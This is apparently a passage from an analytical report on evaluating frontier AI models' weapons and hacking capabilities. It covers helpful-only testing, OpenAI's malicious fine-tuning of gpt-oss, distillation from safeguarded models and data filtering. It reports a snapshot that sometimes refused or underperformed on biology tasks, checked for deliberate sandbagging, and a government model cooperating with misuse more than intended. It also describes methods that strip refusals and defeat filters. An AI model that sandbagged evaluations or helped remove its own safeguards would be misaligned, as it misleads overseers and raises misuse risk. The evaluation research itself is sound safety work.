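- **Several of the most important tests were harmless.** The model had no reason to hold back on these. They included the automated tests about new weapons and an exercise in which biologists planned how to protect a crop, all of which used the final model.

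How much an understated score matters depends on the conclusion it supports. A model reaches CB-1, Anthropic's lower threshold, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic already treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, so higher scores would not change that conclusion.

The higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The two weaknesses that counted most against the model were a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgment. Much of the evidence for both came from red-teaming and trials that used the helpful-only snapshot. If that snapshot was worse at science than the final model, Anthropic may have underestimated Mythos 5 in both areas.

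Some evidence points the other way, because Anthropic also saw the lack of original ideas in the crop exercise, which used the final model. So the audit is good evidence that open hesitation had little effect on the automated scores, but it can't show that the snapshot was as capable as the final model. That is the larger uncertainty in such a close decision, and directly comparing the two models on harmless scientific tasks would have reduced it.

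Three months later, another early helpful-only snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic used this snapshot for red-teaming and for several of the automated scores. The card's detailed account contradicts its summary, which lists all the evaluations as run on the final snapshot. The grader found no sign of deliberate underperformance in 500 of the early snapshot's transcripts, though one ended in gibberish, apparently because of a technical fault. The result is encouraging but weak evidence of improvement, because at the earlier rate of 0.5%, a sample of that size would contain only two or three cases on average.

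Anthropic was more open this time about a possible loss of quality. Red-teamers had complained that the model guessed figures, made overoptimistic plans and offered few new ideas. Anthropic also saw some of these problems in the final model, but wrote that they "may be more pronounced" in the helpful-only version and that it was working on remedies. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the higher threshold, again partly because of weak ideas and poor strategic judgment.

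### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

OpenAI uses its corrected scores to assess laboratory knowledge that might help a novice. To assess abilities that might help an expert create a new threat, it adds results from a helpful-only version of the model where the released model's training would make it refuse.

OpenAI also publishes some of the direct comparisons that are missing for Mythos 5. In a test of predicting how small changes affect a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. In a test of predicting how well certain viruses enter cells, they scored 0.42 and 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. The helpful-only version did slightly worse on the first test and slightly better on the second, and was well below the threshold on both. These results give outsiders some evidence to check, but two tests can't rule out a loss of quality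 elsewhere, such as in long conversations with experts.

Before Astra's release, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested it with the filters off. SecureBio had both a helpful-only version and one with refusals. The headline virology scores, of about 58%, came from the version with refusals and exclude the questions it refused. The helpful-only version was tested on rebuilding published biological AI models, and it reached 83% of the original models' performance.

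Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a similar test. It defines its critical capability levels by what a model could do without additional mitigations, so a score lowered by refusals would be the wrong one to compare with them. The definition doesn't specify how testers should remove refusals or what they should do about any that remain. Anthropic's experience shows that those details can matter when a model is close to a threshold.

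Companies that publish their weights have the strongest reason to run helpful-only tests, since anyone can make a helpful-only version of their models. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Alibaba had reported that Qwen 2.5 seldom complied with requests about crime and fraud, but that result applies only until someone retrains the model.

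### Willingness and ability

A helpful-only test shows what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. In the orange-juice example, even a perfect helpful-only test would have shown only 45, compared with 85 for the fully improved model.

OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because more fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out more capability. Anthropic's red-teamers went somewhat beyond removing refusals by giving the helpful-only Mythos 5 web search and research tools. They found that it still invented citations and data, and lost track of constraints in long sessions. Anthropic expects that better software and prompting could reduce both problems, and a state could have its own specialists work on those improvements for months. Evaluators can't match those resources, but they can train a helpful-only model on dangerous tasks themselves.

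## Training the model for dangerous tasks: the gpt-oss experiment

OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released that August. Its researchers took a nearly finished copy of the model, trained it to stop refusing requests, and then trained it to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological weapons and hacking, a process they called malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most detailed public account of such a test.

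Until then, developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this useful but incomplete, because an attacker can retrain the model. OpenAI also had to get the answer right before release, because it can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month.

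The researchers wanted to know whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to the level of danger OpenAI calls High, and whether releasing the model would give attackers more than they could get from existing open models. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also tracks the danger of AI speeding up AI research, but the researchers left it out because gpt-oss was not close to High there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

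### The attacker OpenAI assumed

OpenAI's imagined attacker understands machine learning, has good software and computers for training models, can collect material on dangerous subjects, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. But the attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so has to start from the weights OpenAI published.

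The researchers then gave the attacker OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which the company uses for its reasoning models and few real attackers would have. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The method suits an attacker because it can improve a finished model without erasing its existing reasoning skills.

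### How the training worked

The researchers began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with a little tuning the model kept its score on general tests such as the GPQA science questions. This is some evidence that the training did not damage the model's abilities, but it is not conclusive, because GPQA is multiple-choice and Dombrowski and colleagues found that such tests can miss damage to a model's written answers.

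For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because browsing had substantially raised the biology scores of OpenAI's earlier models. They used public sets of biology questions, some of OpenAI's own, and the browsing exercises behind the company's Deep Research tool. In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers used o3, which Los Alamos runs on its supercomputer, to insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

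For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or deciphers data to find a hidden piece of text. Some were at high-school level, some were at college level and some had no difficulty rating. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model could type commands and use standard security tools in a terminal, and it could browse the web. OpenAI blocked websites that published solutions and saw no cheating with the browser.

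### What the model gained in biology

The largest jump came on written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. OpenAI had developed the questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer. Human experts scored about 20%, and the fine-tuned model scored higher.

On the other three tests, the fine-tuned model did less well against experts:

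| Test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon's written questions | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual expert | Between the two marks |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% for a strong expert, 42% for a median one | Below both marks |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the experts |

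A strong expert here means one at the 80th percentile. OpenAI built a new test, TroubleshootingBench, by asking scientists with doctorates to write down procedures they had used themselves that weren't available online, and to describe what happens when someone gets a step wrong. The test comes closer than the others to measuring the hands-on knowledge that a novice lacks.

Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 as their main comparison because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit knowledge test and lower on the other three. On four of SecureBio's own tests, the two models did about equally well on average. SecureBio then tried longer design tasks, tasks with software tools and manual red-teaming, and found gpt-oss less reliable and shallower than o3, according to OpenAI's model card.

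The fine-tuned gpt-oss usually scored highest among open models, but seldom by much. On SecureBio's tests, it beat DeepSeek R1-0528 by about 3 to 5 points. Two newer Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out after SecureBio had finished. OpenAI tested both and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. The later conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls the net new harm from the release "limited".

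### What the model gained in hacking

Fine-tuning made little difference in hacking. The model's score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, leaving it 3 percentage points below o3's.

OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to string several steps of an attack together. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty, and all were simpler than a real company's network. Every model scored 0% on them without hints. (Wallace and colleagues imply that some succeeded with hints, but the model card reports that none did.)

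The researchers then tried other ways to raise the scores. They trained gpt-oss to imitate a stronger model's successful solutions, and they had it propose several next steps at each point and choose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

Sheer repetition looked more promising. An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked can simply keep trying, and Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts that would take. They fitted this curve to the model's scores:

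*share solved within k attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))*

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *α* reflects how much each retry adds. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each retry adds less. If *p* is 5%, the model would solve 75% of challenges within about 27 independent attempts, but with an *α* of 0.5 it would need about 730.

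For the professional challenges, the fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts. The researchers call this a naive estimate. It may well be too optimistic, because the curve always rises to 100% eventually, while a real set of challenges may include some the model would never solve.

Still, 367 attempts is not many for a state. Wallace and colleagues think well-resourced attackers could make that many where nobody is watching, for example when searching published source code for flaws. On a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

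Repeated attempts did not improve the model's scores in biology, where the researchers had it answer the same multiple-choice questions many times and took its most common answer. The model can see when it has solved a hacking challenge, but it has no way to know which of its answers to a biology question is right. A state could check answers in a laboratory, but slowly and at some expense.

### Why the two subjects differed

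Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search. The specialised biology training seems to have contributed less. The model stayed below expert level at debugging protocols, the skill the researchers had targeted most directly.

Neither of the changes that worked in biology helped much with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%.

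Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives some reason to think that refusals played a part. Meta ran gpt-oss-120b on hacking challenges different from OpenAI's and saw several "soft refusals", in which the model outlined a strategy but did not carry it out. A simple count of refusals could miss these. But removing refusals brought no meaningful gain on OpenAI's hacking tests, so refusals probably did not lower the model's scores much there.

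The model's mistakes in hacking were mostly general ones. It wasted time on slow commands, misread the output of its tools, ignored hints, and gave up too early on approaches that might have worked. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools before the experiment, and these mistakes remained, so training on another 264 puzzles was unlikely to correct them.

An evaluator who measures the effect of fine-tuning in one field can't assume it will be similar in another, because the effect depends on what limits the model's performance. Training helps a lot if the model refuses tasks or lacks a tool, but may help very little if it is bad at long tasks in general.

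### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to check its method before the release. METR (2025) published its own account, written under a nondisclosure agreement and subject to OpenAI's approval. METR says the approval did not change its conclusions, but that one passage comparing the final paper with a confidential draft was removed.

In the review, OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. This limit is understandable for a company about to release a model, but it ruled out slower improvements that a weapons programme would have time for, such as having experts write a large new training set.

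METR made 17 recommendations. It reports that OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. METR considered six of the 17 urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five and partly addressed the sixth. According to OpenAI's model card, the company acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all three reviewers, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

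Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, then reran every model. It also added the training data with planted errors and reported separately how much of each failure came from refusals. It turned down some of the reviewers' urgent suggestions, including one to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in some experiments and expected little from doing it in the rest.

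METR judged that OpenAI had not fully carried out one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not disclose them, explain why it chose them or say how it had registered them.

OpenAI's o3 had already passed the expert marks on three of the company's four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so the judgement that a model was below High seemed to depend heavily on that one test. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model beat the strong individual expert and none beat the experts' combined answers, so whether a model passed depended on which mark OpenAI used. A year later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra listed a threshold for each of these tests, but the thresholds alone don't show outsiders how many a model has to cross.

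METR also notes in a footnote that OpenAI had not asked it whether gpt-oss would be dangerous in the hands of someone with more resources than the assumed attacker. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the result. A state weapons programme would be outside the review for the same reason. METR also did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, so its review supports the quality of the testing more than the decision to release.

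### How close this comes to a state's worst case

Wallace and colleagues set out to estimate what the most sophisticated actors could do, but the attacker they describe is much less capable. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes describing attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, facilities, money and time. OpenAI specified the skill and the money, and assumed the attacker could collect relevant data. It did not give the attacker a laboratory, a large staff or years to work.

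OpenAI probably did not have states in mind when it considered biological threats. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, OpenAI's policy mentions novices, experts, terrorists and non-state actors. The High threshold also concerns novices, so a finding that fine-tuned gpt-oss was below it is weak evidence about whether the model could help a state's specialists.

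OpenAI's researchers may have been more skilled at machine learning than most states. They knew the model and had some of the world's best training software. But a state could do more in almost every other respect, and the researchers acknowledge several of their experiment's limits.

The training data sets were small and covered the necessary skills unevenly. The hacking set had plenty of code-breaking puzzles but no zero-days, which are real flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. A state's hacking agency would have examples from its own operations, and a weapons programme could add classified records.

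The model's tools were a browser, a terminal and a simple scaffold. Wallace and colleagues cite work that got better results by having a lead agent assign tasks to other agents, and they also suggest specialist software and teams of different models. Better tools might have helped with some of the problems that held gpt-oss back in hacking, such as losing track of time. A new scaffold had greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on an earlier hacking test.

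OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's original training data and cut several biology data sets by about half. The researchers did not put any of it back. One reason to think this hardly mattered, they say, is that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. But they also think that many dangerous abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and that restoring the filtered documents might help. Casper and colleagues note that filtering has removed biological knowledge much more effectively from other models, so the o4-mini comparison may only show that OpenAI's filter was weak. The comparison also does not show what would happen if a state added material that was never public.

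OpenAI did not fine-tune the open models it compared with gpt-oss (Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking and DeepSeek R1), and it ran them without browsing in its own biology tests. This was the cautious choice for deciding whether to release gpt-oss, because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But a state could train several open models and keep the best, and the experiment doesn't put an upper bound on how capable that model would be.

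The scores are also noisy, with margins of error of several percentage points on some tests. OpenAI interprets them inconsistently in the model card, describing the biology tests as a search for the model's upper limit but calling the hacking scores likely lower bounds. Both sets of scores are lower bounds on what a state could do with the model.

The results are still informative. A state with the weights and good engineers could presumably do at least as well as OpenAI did in a short time with mostly ordinary data. But even after a very capable team had trained it, the model remained worse than experts at debugging protocols and could not get through an easy practice network unaided. This is evidence against the fear that a million dollars of extra training can turn any mediocre model into an expert weapons adviser. To do better, a state would have needed something OpenAI lacked, such as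 better data, better tools or a better starting model.

### Tests since then

Other developers have been slow to run similar tests. Meta's May 2026 report on Code World Model, a small open-weight model for programming, includes no malicious fine-tuning. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and said it intended to explore fine-tuning in future assessments. But anyone can download the weights, and a single expert can retrain the model and publish the result for everyone else.

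The US company Thinking Machines has run a test more like OpenAI's. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it fine-tuned versions of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small because it did not regard refusals as a lasting safeguard. It also hired outside testers, including the nonprofit FAR.AI, which tested for weapons and hacking capabilities. They found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Like OpenAI's comparison with Kimi K2, this measures the added danger of one release. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could still bring open models to a dangerous level.

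Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, has endorsed this kind of testing in principle. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. Their strongest type of attacker has proprietary data, and money and computing power comparable to a developer's, which makes it much closer to a state than OpenAI's attacker was. However, their account of GLM-5.3's release mentions evaluations by selected security partners but no fine-tuning of this kind.

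Attackers may also need less expertise than they did in 2025. In October 2026, Reflection AI released the weights of its model Beam along with its recipes for post-training, the training that follows a model's first general training (Deutscher 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*). Such recipes help honest developers adapt a model, but they could also save an attacker some trial and error.

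The capability levels in OpenAI's experiment are badly out of date, especially in hacking. In August 2025, OpenAI considered its best released models well below High in that field. By September 2026, it had concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, a higher level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra's weights are not public, but open models such as GLM-5.3 have also advanced.

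Progress in biology has been less even. No model in the 2025 experiment reached expert level on unpublished protocols, but Astra has since exceeded it. Even Astra is still below expert level on published protocols.

The finding that fine-tuning added little in hacking may be out of date too. A general weakness at long tasks limited gpt-oss, and newer models are much better at those tasks. Specialised training might now add more, because a model that can finish a long attack can use specialist knowledge. Or it might add less, if developers have already taught their models most of what an attacker would. Evaluators would have to repeat the experiment on a current open model to find out.

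## Adding restricted data by training or retrieval

OpenAI trained gpt-oss mostly on material that a determined attacker could have collected or written. A weapons programme could also use its own records, and outside evaluators cannot replicate that. They can instead give a model harmless records it has never seen and measure how much its performance improves.

### What the records contain

A weapons programme's archive includes failures that scientific papers usually leave out, such as designs that failed their tests, batches that came out wrong, and explanations that staff ruled out. It also contains measurements that outsiders cannot legally or practically repeat, and simulations that staff have corrected against those measurements. Its working procedures may include small details that a published paper would omit.

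Evidence from harmless chemistry suggests that tested procedures are much more useful than plausible ones. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) compared expert-checked procedures from a chemistry journal with procedures that models wrote for the same tasks. Another AI model scored each one from 0 to 8. The published procedures averaged 4.6, compared with 2.6 for those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8 for those by Meta's open-weight Llama. Claude's versions contained about twice as many of the expected technical terms as the published ones, so they would have looked better to anyone who checked only for those terms. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes, but a weapons archive may hold thousands of procedures that somebody has carried out.

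Evaluators can't reproduce such an archive because its contents are secret and would cost too much to recreate. The records come from decades of work with special facilities and materials. Evaluators also can't have a model write realistic imitations, because a model that could write accurate ones would already have the missing knowledge.

They also don't know how good the real records are. Old archives can be incomplete, handwritten, badly indexed or wrong, and a state might need years to make its records usable. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot programme that uses AI to manage the classification of sensitive information. In its memo, the Pentagon blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

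### Three ways to supply them

Continued pretraining trains the model on new documents using the same method as its original training. Staff scan and clean the records, then feed them to the model as plain text. The model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Staff don't have to write any questions, but much of the training goes into predicting unimportant text, such as the standard wording of a memo.

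Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs takes more preparation. Staff or another model must turn the records into questions with correct answers, and the training adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) cautions that training a model to follow instructions, which also uses such pairs, doesn't necessarily teach it anything new. It may only change how the model presents what it has already learned.

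Retrieval gives a model access to the archive without changing the model's weights. Software splits the archive into short passages and indexes them. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages that seem most relevant and adds them to the prompt. A more capable model can run several searches, using the results of one to decide on the next.

A state could combine all three, for example by training a model on the general language and methods of its programme and letting it look up the measurements.

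### Facts, skills and mistakes

Retrieval is usually the better way to supply new facts, because models learn them badly from fine-tuning. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, used companies' fine-tuning services to teach five models new information, such as recent news and profiles of people. The models averaged 37% accuracy when tested on how well they could generalise from it, and two Gemini models failed to learn the new material at all. These services give customers little control over the training, so a state with the weights could probably do better.

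Turning the records into questions and answers helps, according to *From Style to Facts* (2025), a large comparison of fine-tuning methods. But models that could recall a new fact when asked directly were still generally poor at using it in reasoning that took several steps. That is a serious weakness for engineering work, where a measurement is often one input to a long calculation.

Retrieval gives the model a fact only if the search finds it. To explain why a component failed, the model might need a test report, a supplier's record and a note about a design change, all from different decades. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) points out that researchers know less about how well retrieval works on questions that combine several pieces of evidence.

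Training has a clearer advantage for skills. A manual can describe how to diagnose a fault, but a model that trains on thousands of solved cases gets practice at it. However, the model may also learn the style of the test. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* warns that after training on questions and answers, better reasoning is hard to separate from familiarity with the format. Someone who hasn't seen the training data should therefore write the test questions, preferably in a different format.

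The methods also produce different mistakes. A model with retrieval can show which document it used, so staff can check the answer. If the search fails, though, the model may answer from general knowledge without indicating that it has done so. A model trained on the restricted data may mix up two similar tests and can't reliably name its source. Staff would also find it hard to remove a figure that later proved wrong. The trained model might reveal a secret to a user without clearance, whereas a retrieval system can check each user's clearance before it opens a document.

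### Training on harmless answers

How much the training data must resemble the dangerous task is an important question for evaluators, who can only use the harmless kind. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested this for chemical weapons, using a small-scale form of distillation in three stages:

1. They wrote questions about harmless chemistry related to the dangerous tasks.
2. They collected answers from a safeguarded model, usually Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had little reason to refuse.
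3. They fine-tuned an open model on the questions and answers, starting from a version without refusals.

They then gave the open model eight chemical weapons tasks and compared it with a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which represented what the stronger model could do without restrictions. Their main measure was the share of the gap that the training closed:

*share of gap recovered = (fine-tuned score − original score) / (Claude's score − original score)*

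All four open models the researchers tried improved. Llama 3.3 70B gained the most, recovering 38.8% of the gap, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained the least, recovering 24.7%. When trained on their own answers or on chemistry textbooks, the models gained little or got worse, so the improvement came from Claude's answers and not just from more training on chemistry.

The textbook result also gives a rough comparison between continued pretraining and question-and-answer training. The textbooks contained 14 million tokens and Claude's answers 9.7 million, so the amount of text can't explain the difference in results. The content might explain it, since the textbooks covered only school and undergraduate chemistry.

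The researchers also varied the subject of the training data, again using Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and Llama 3.3 70B:

| Subject of the training answers | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|
| A more distant branch of chemistry | 11.2% |
| Biology | 16.9% |
| The closest branch of chemistry, without practical procedures | 28.6% |
| The closest branch, with harmless practical procedures | 33.7% |
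| Chemical weapons, excluding the chemicals in the test | 50.9% |

Training on the harmless procedures was about two-thirds as effective as training on the weapons answers, so an evaluator who used only harmless data would have missed about a third of the gain available from directly relevant data. Using a better teacher model made an even bigger difference. Llama recovered 71.1% of the original gap when it was trained on harmless answers from the newer Claude Opus 4.

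Stronger filters did not prevent this. A version of Claude with strict filters refused 99.92% of the researchers' harmless chemistry questions. But when they asked it about everyday processes that involve chemistry, its answers improved Llama about as much as those from an unfiltered Claude had.

In slides about the study, Kaunismaa and colleagues say that about 1,000 examples were enough for a significant gain. On some tasks the model stopped improving after 500, while on others it was still improving at 10,000. A weapons programme could plausibly have its specialists write a thousand good examples in a few months.

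The scores are less certain than they look because the AI judge noticed only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted, though it agreed with human experts 88% of the time on which of two answers was better. One mistake can ruin a chemical procedure, so recovering 40% of the gap in scores might mean recovering much less of the gap in practical ability.

The study also doesn't measure what secret records would add. Even the weapons answers came from Claude, so they contained its errors and nothing it hadn't already learned. Real records would be better training data, and the journal procedures that outscored Claude suggest that the difference could be large.

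### Putting back what a developer left out

Other researchers have removed a subject from a model's training data and then tried to restore the model's knowledge of it. A state whose model was never trained on its secrets is in a similar position, but in these experiments the evaluators have the advantage of holding the missing documents.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. To filter the training documents, a program searched them for terms connected with biological threats. The strictest version of the filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the collection. In another version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of biological threat knowledge, but did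 about as well as an unfiltered model in other subjects.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 24,453 documents about the missing subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, had failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models were still resistant after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, when the researchers stopped.

That is a large improvement, but the attack still took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost perhaps $100 to $200 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time, because the collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. But a weapons programme already has the relevant documents, so filtering would be least effective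 against the actors with the most data to add.

The filtered models could use the missing information as soon as it was supplied in the prompt. The researchers made 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the models did well when they could read the relevant summary. A further safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this. But the researchers defeated every defence they tested by combining fine-tuning with text in the prompt.

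Giving the models a single paragraph achieved what training them on 305 million tokens had not. The comparison makes retrieval look more effective than it would be in practice, because the researchers had picked the right document in advance and designed the questions to be trivial for anyone who had read it. In a real archive, the model would have to find the document and apply it to a problem that the document doesn't mention. The models were also small and hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so the exact numbers may not hold for a frontier model.

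Later experiments have begun to show how model size affects the recovery of missing knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical text from the training data and then fine-tuned the models on it. Larger models needed less of this text to catch up, relative to the computing power used for their original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences instead of language. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored performance almost completely, though larger models needed more computing power for this. A state with a supercomputer could presumably do either kind of fine-tuning.

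Developers may find methods that work better than filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of a model's training data and alternated its ordinary training with training to predict medical text badly. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. That would hinder a state with few documents to train on, but the state could still put those documents in the prompt.

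Slow relearning is also an uncertain sign that a model lacks knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that complete filtering keeps the removed documents out of the weights but doesn't limit how fast the model can learn them later. In the paper's experiments, a simple rescaling of some weights changed how fast a model learned without changing its answers. A safeguard that looks strong under one set of training conditions might therefore be weaker under others, and a state could try many of them.

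Several companies say they filter dangerous material, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked. OpenAI's finding that halving gpt-oss's biology data made little difference is therefore hard to interpret. An evaluator who gets a low score from a filtered model should at least repeat the test with relevant documents in the prompt.

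### What governments do with classified data

Nearly all the public information about this comes from the United States, and most of it describes models that read classified documents without training on them.

When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, the models were already in use "at the highest level of U.S. national security", according to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the models who said they could work in top-secret environments. Anthropic also said the models would better understand intelligence and defence documents, but did not specify what training had produced this improvement.

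The changes to the model may be modest. In February 2026, Anthropic described the main Claude Gov model as a lightly fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4.5. In tests, it cooperated with apparent misuse much more often than the ordinary model, in some cases more than Anthropic had intended. This is a change in willingness, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the company trained the model on secrets.

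In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported Pentagon plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The training would happen in accredited data centres, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Officials wanted to begin with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The trained models could learn from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which earlier models had only been able to read.

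AFCEA, a US association for people who work in military communications and intelligence, describes a similar sequence. A model first trains on unclassified military text to learn the vocabulary and usual document forms. It then trains on selected classified records, on a system with no internet connection.

There seems to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon's training on classified data has begun. Fortune (2026) reported that the military version of ChatGPT that arrived in late summer handles sensitive but unclassified information and does not use it for training.

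The US government is acquiring the means to do more. In May the Pentagon reached agreements with seven companies to use their AI on classified systems (Associated Press, *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*, 2026). In July the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced an AI cloud in secure data centres for intelligence and defence agencies (Constantin, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, 2026).

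The nuclear weapons laboratories are expanding their computing too. The cloud that NNSA built with Amazon for secret weapons data will run the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up science with AI. It's unclear from the announcement whether models will train on weapons data or only read it. NNSA also plans two new supercomputers at Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision (NNSA, 2026).

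Retrieval makes it easier to switch models, which a state may need to do if it falls out with a supplier. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to restrict mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused. By September 2026, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models, according to an official cited in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). An agency that uses retrieval can connect its archive to a new model, but one that has trained secrets into a model has to repeat the training. Since better models come out every few months, even a state that could train its own version might often choose retrieval.

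A government may also use a model less well than a private customer does. One US official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could take 20 minutes with Claude at home, because the government systems didn't let the official build agents or connect the AI to email. The official was describing an unclassified office service, not a weapons laboratory, but the example shows that having the data and the model doesn't guarantee having good software to connect them.

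### A stand-in for secret records

Evaluators could estimate the value of restricted data by using an archive from a harmless field. Suppose a pottery manufacturer has 30 years of unpublished kiln records, including failed firings and the reasons staff gave for them. The evaluators could withhold the last five years of records and turn the faults in them into 100 test problems. A model given the older records would then have to apply them to new cases rather than look up the answers.

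The evaluators also need a fair comparison. Any collection of pottery documents might help the model a little, so they give one copy the same amount of published text on ceramics, with the same training and search tools. The results might look like this (the scores are invented):

| What the model has | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No extra documents | 40 |
| Published text, by training and retrieval | 48 |
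| Company archive, by training only | 55 |
| Company archive, by retrieval only | 62 |
| Company archive, by training and retrieval | 68 |
| The most useful archive pages, chosen by the company's experts | 80 |

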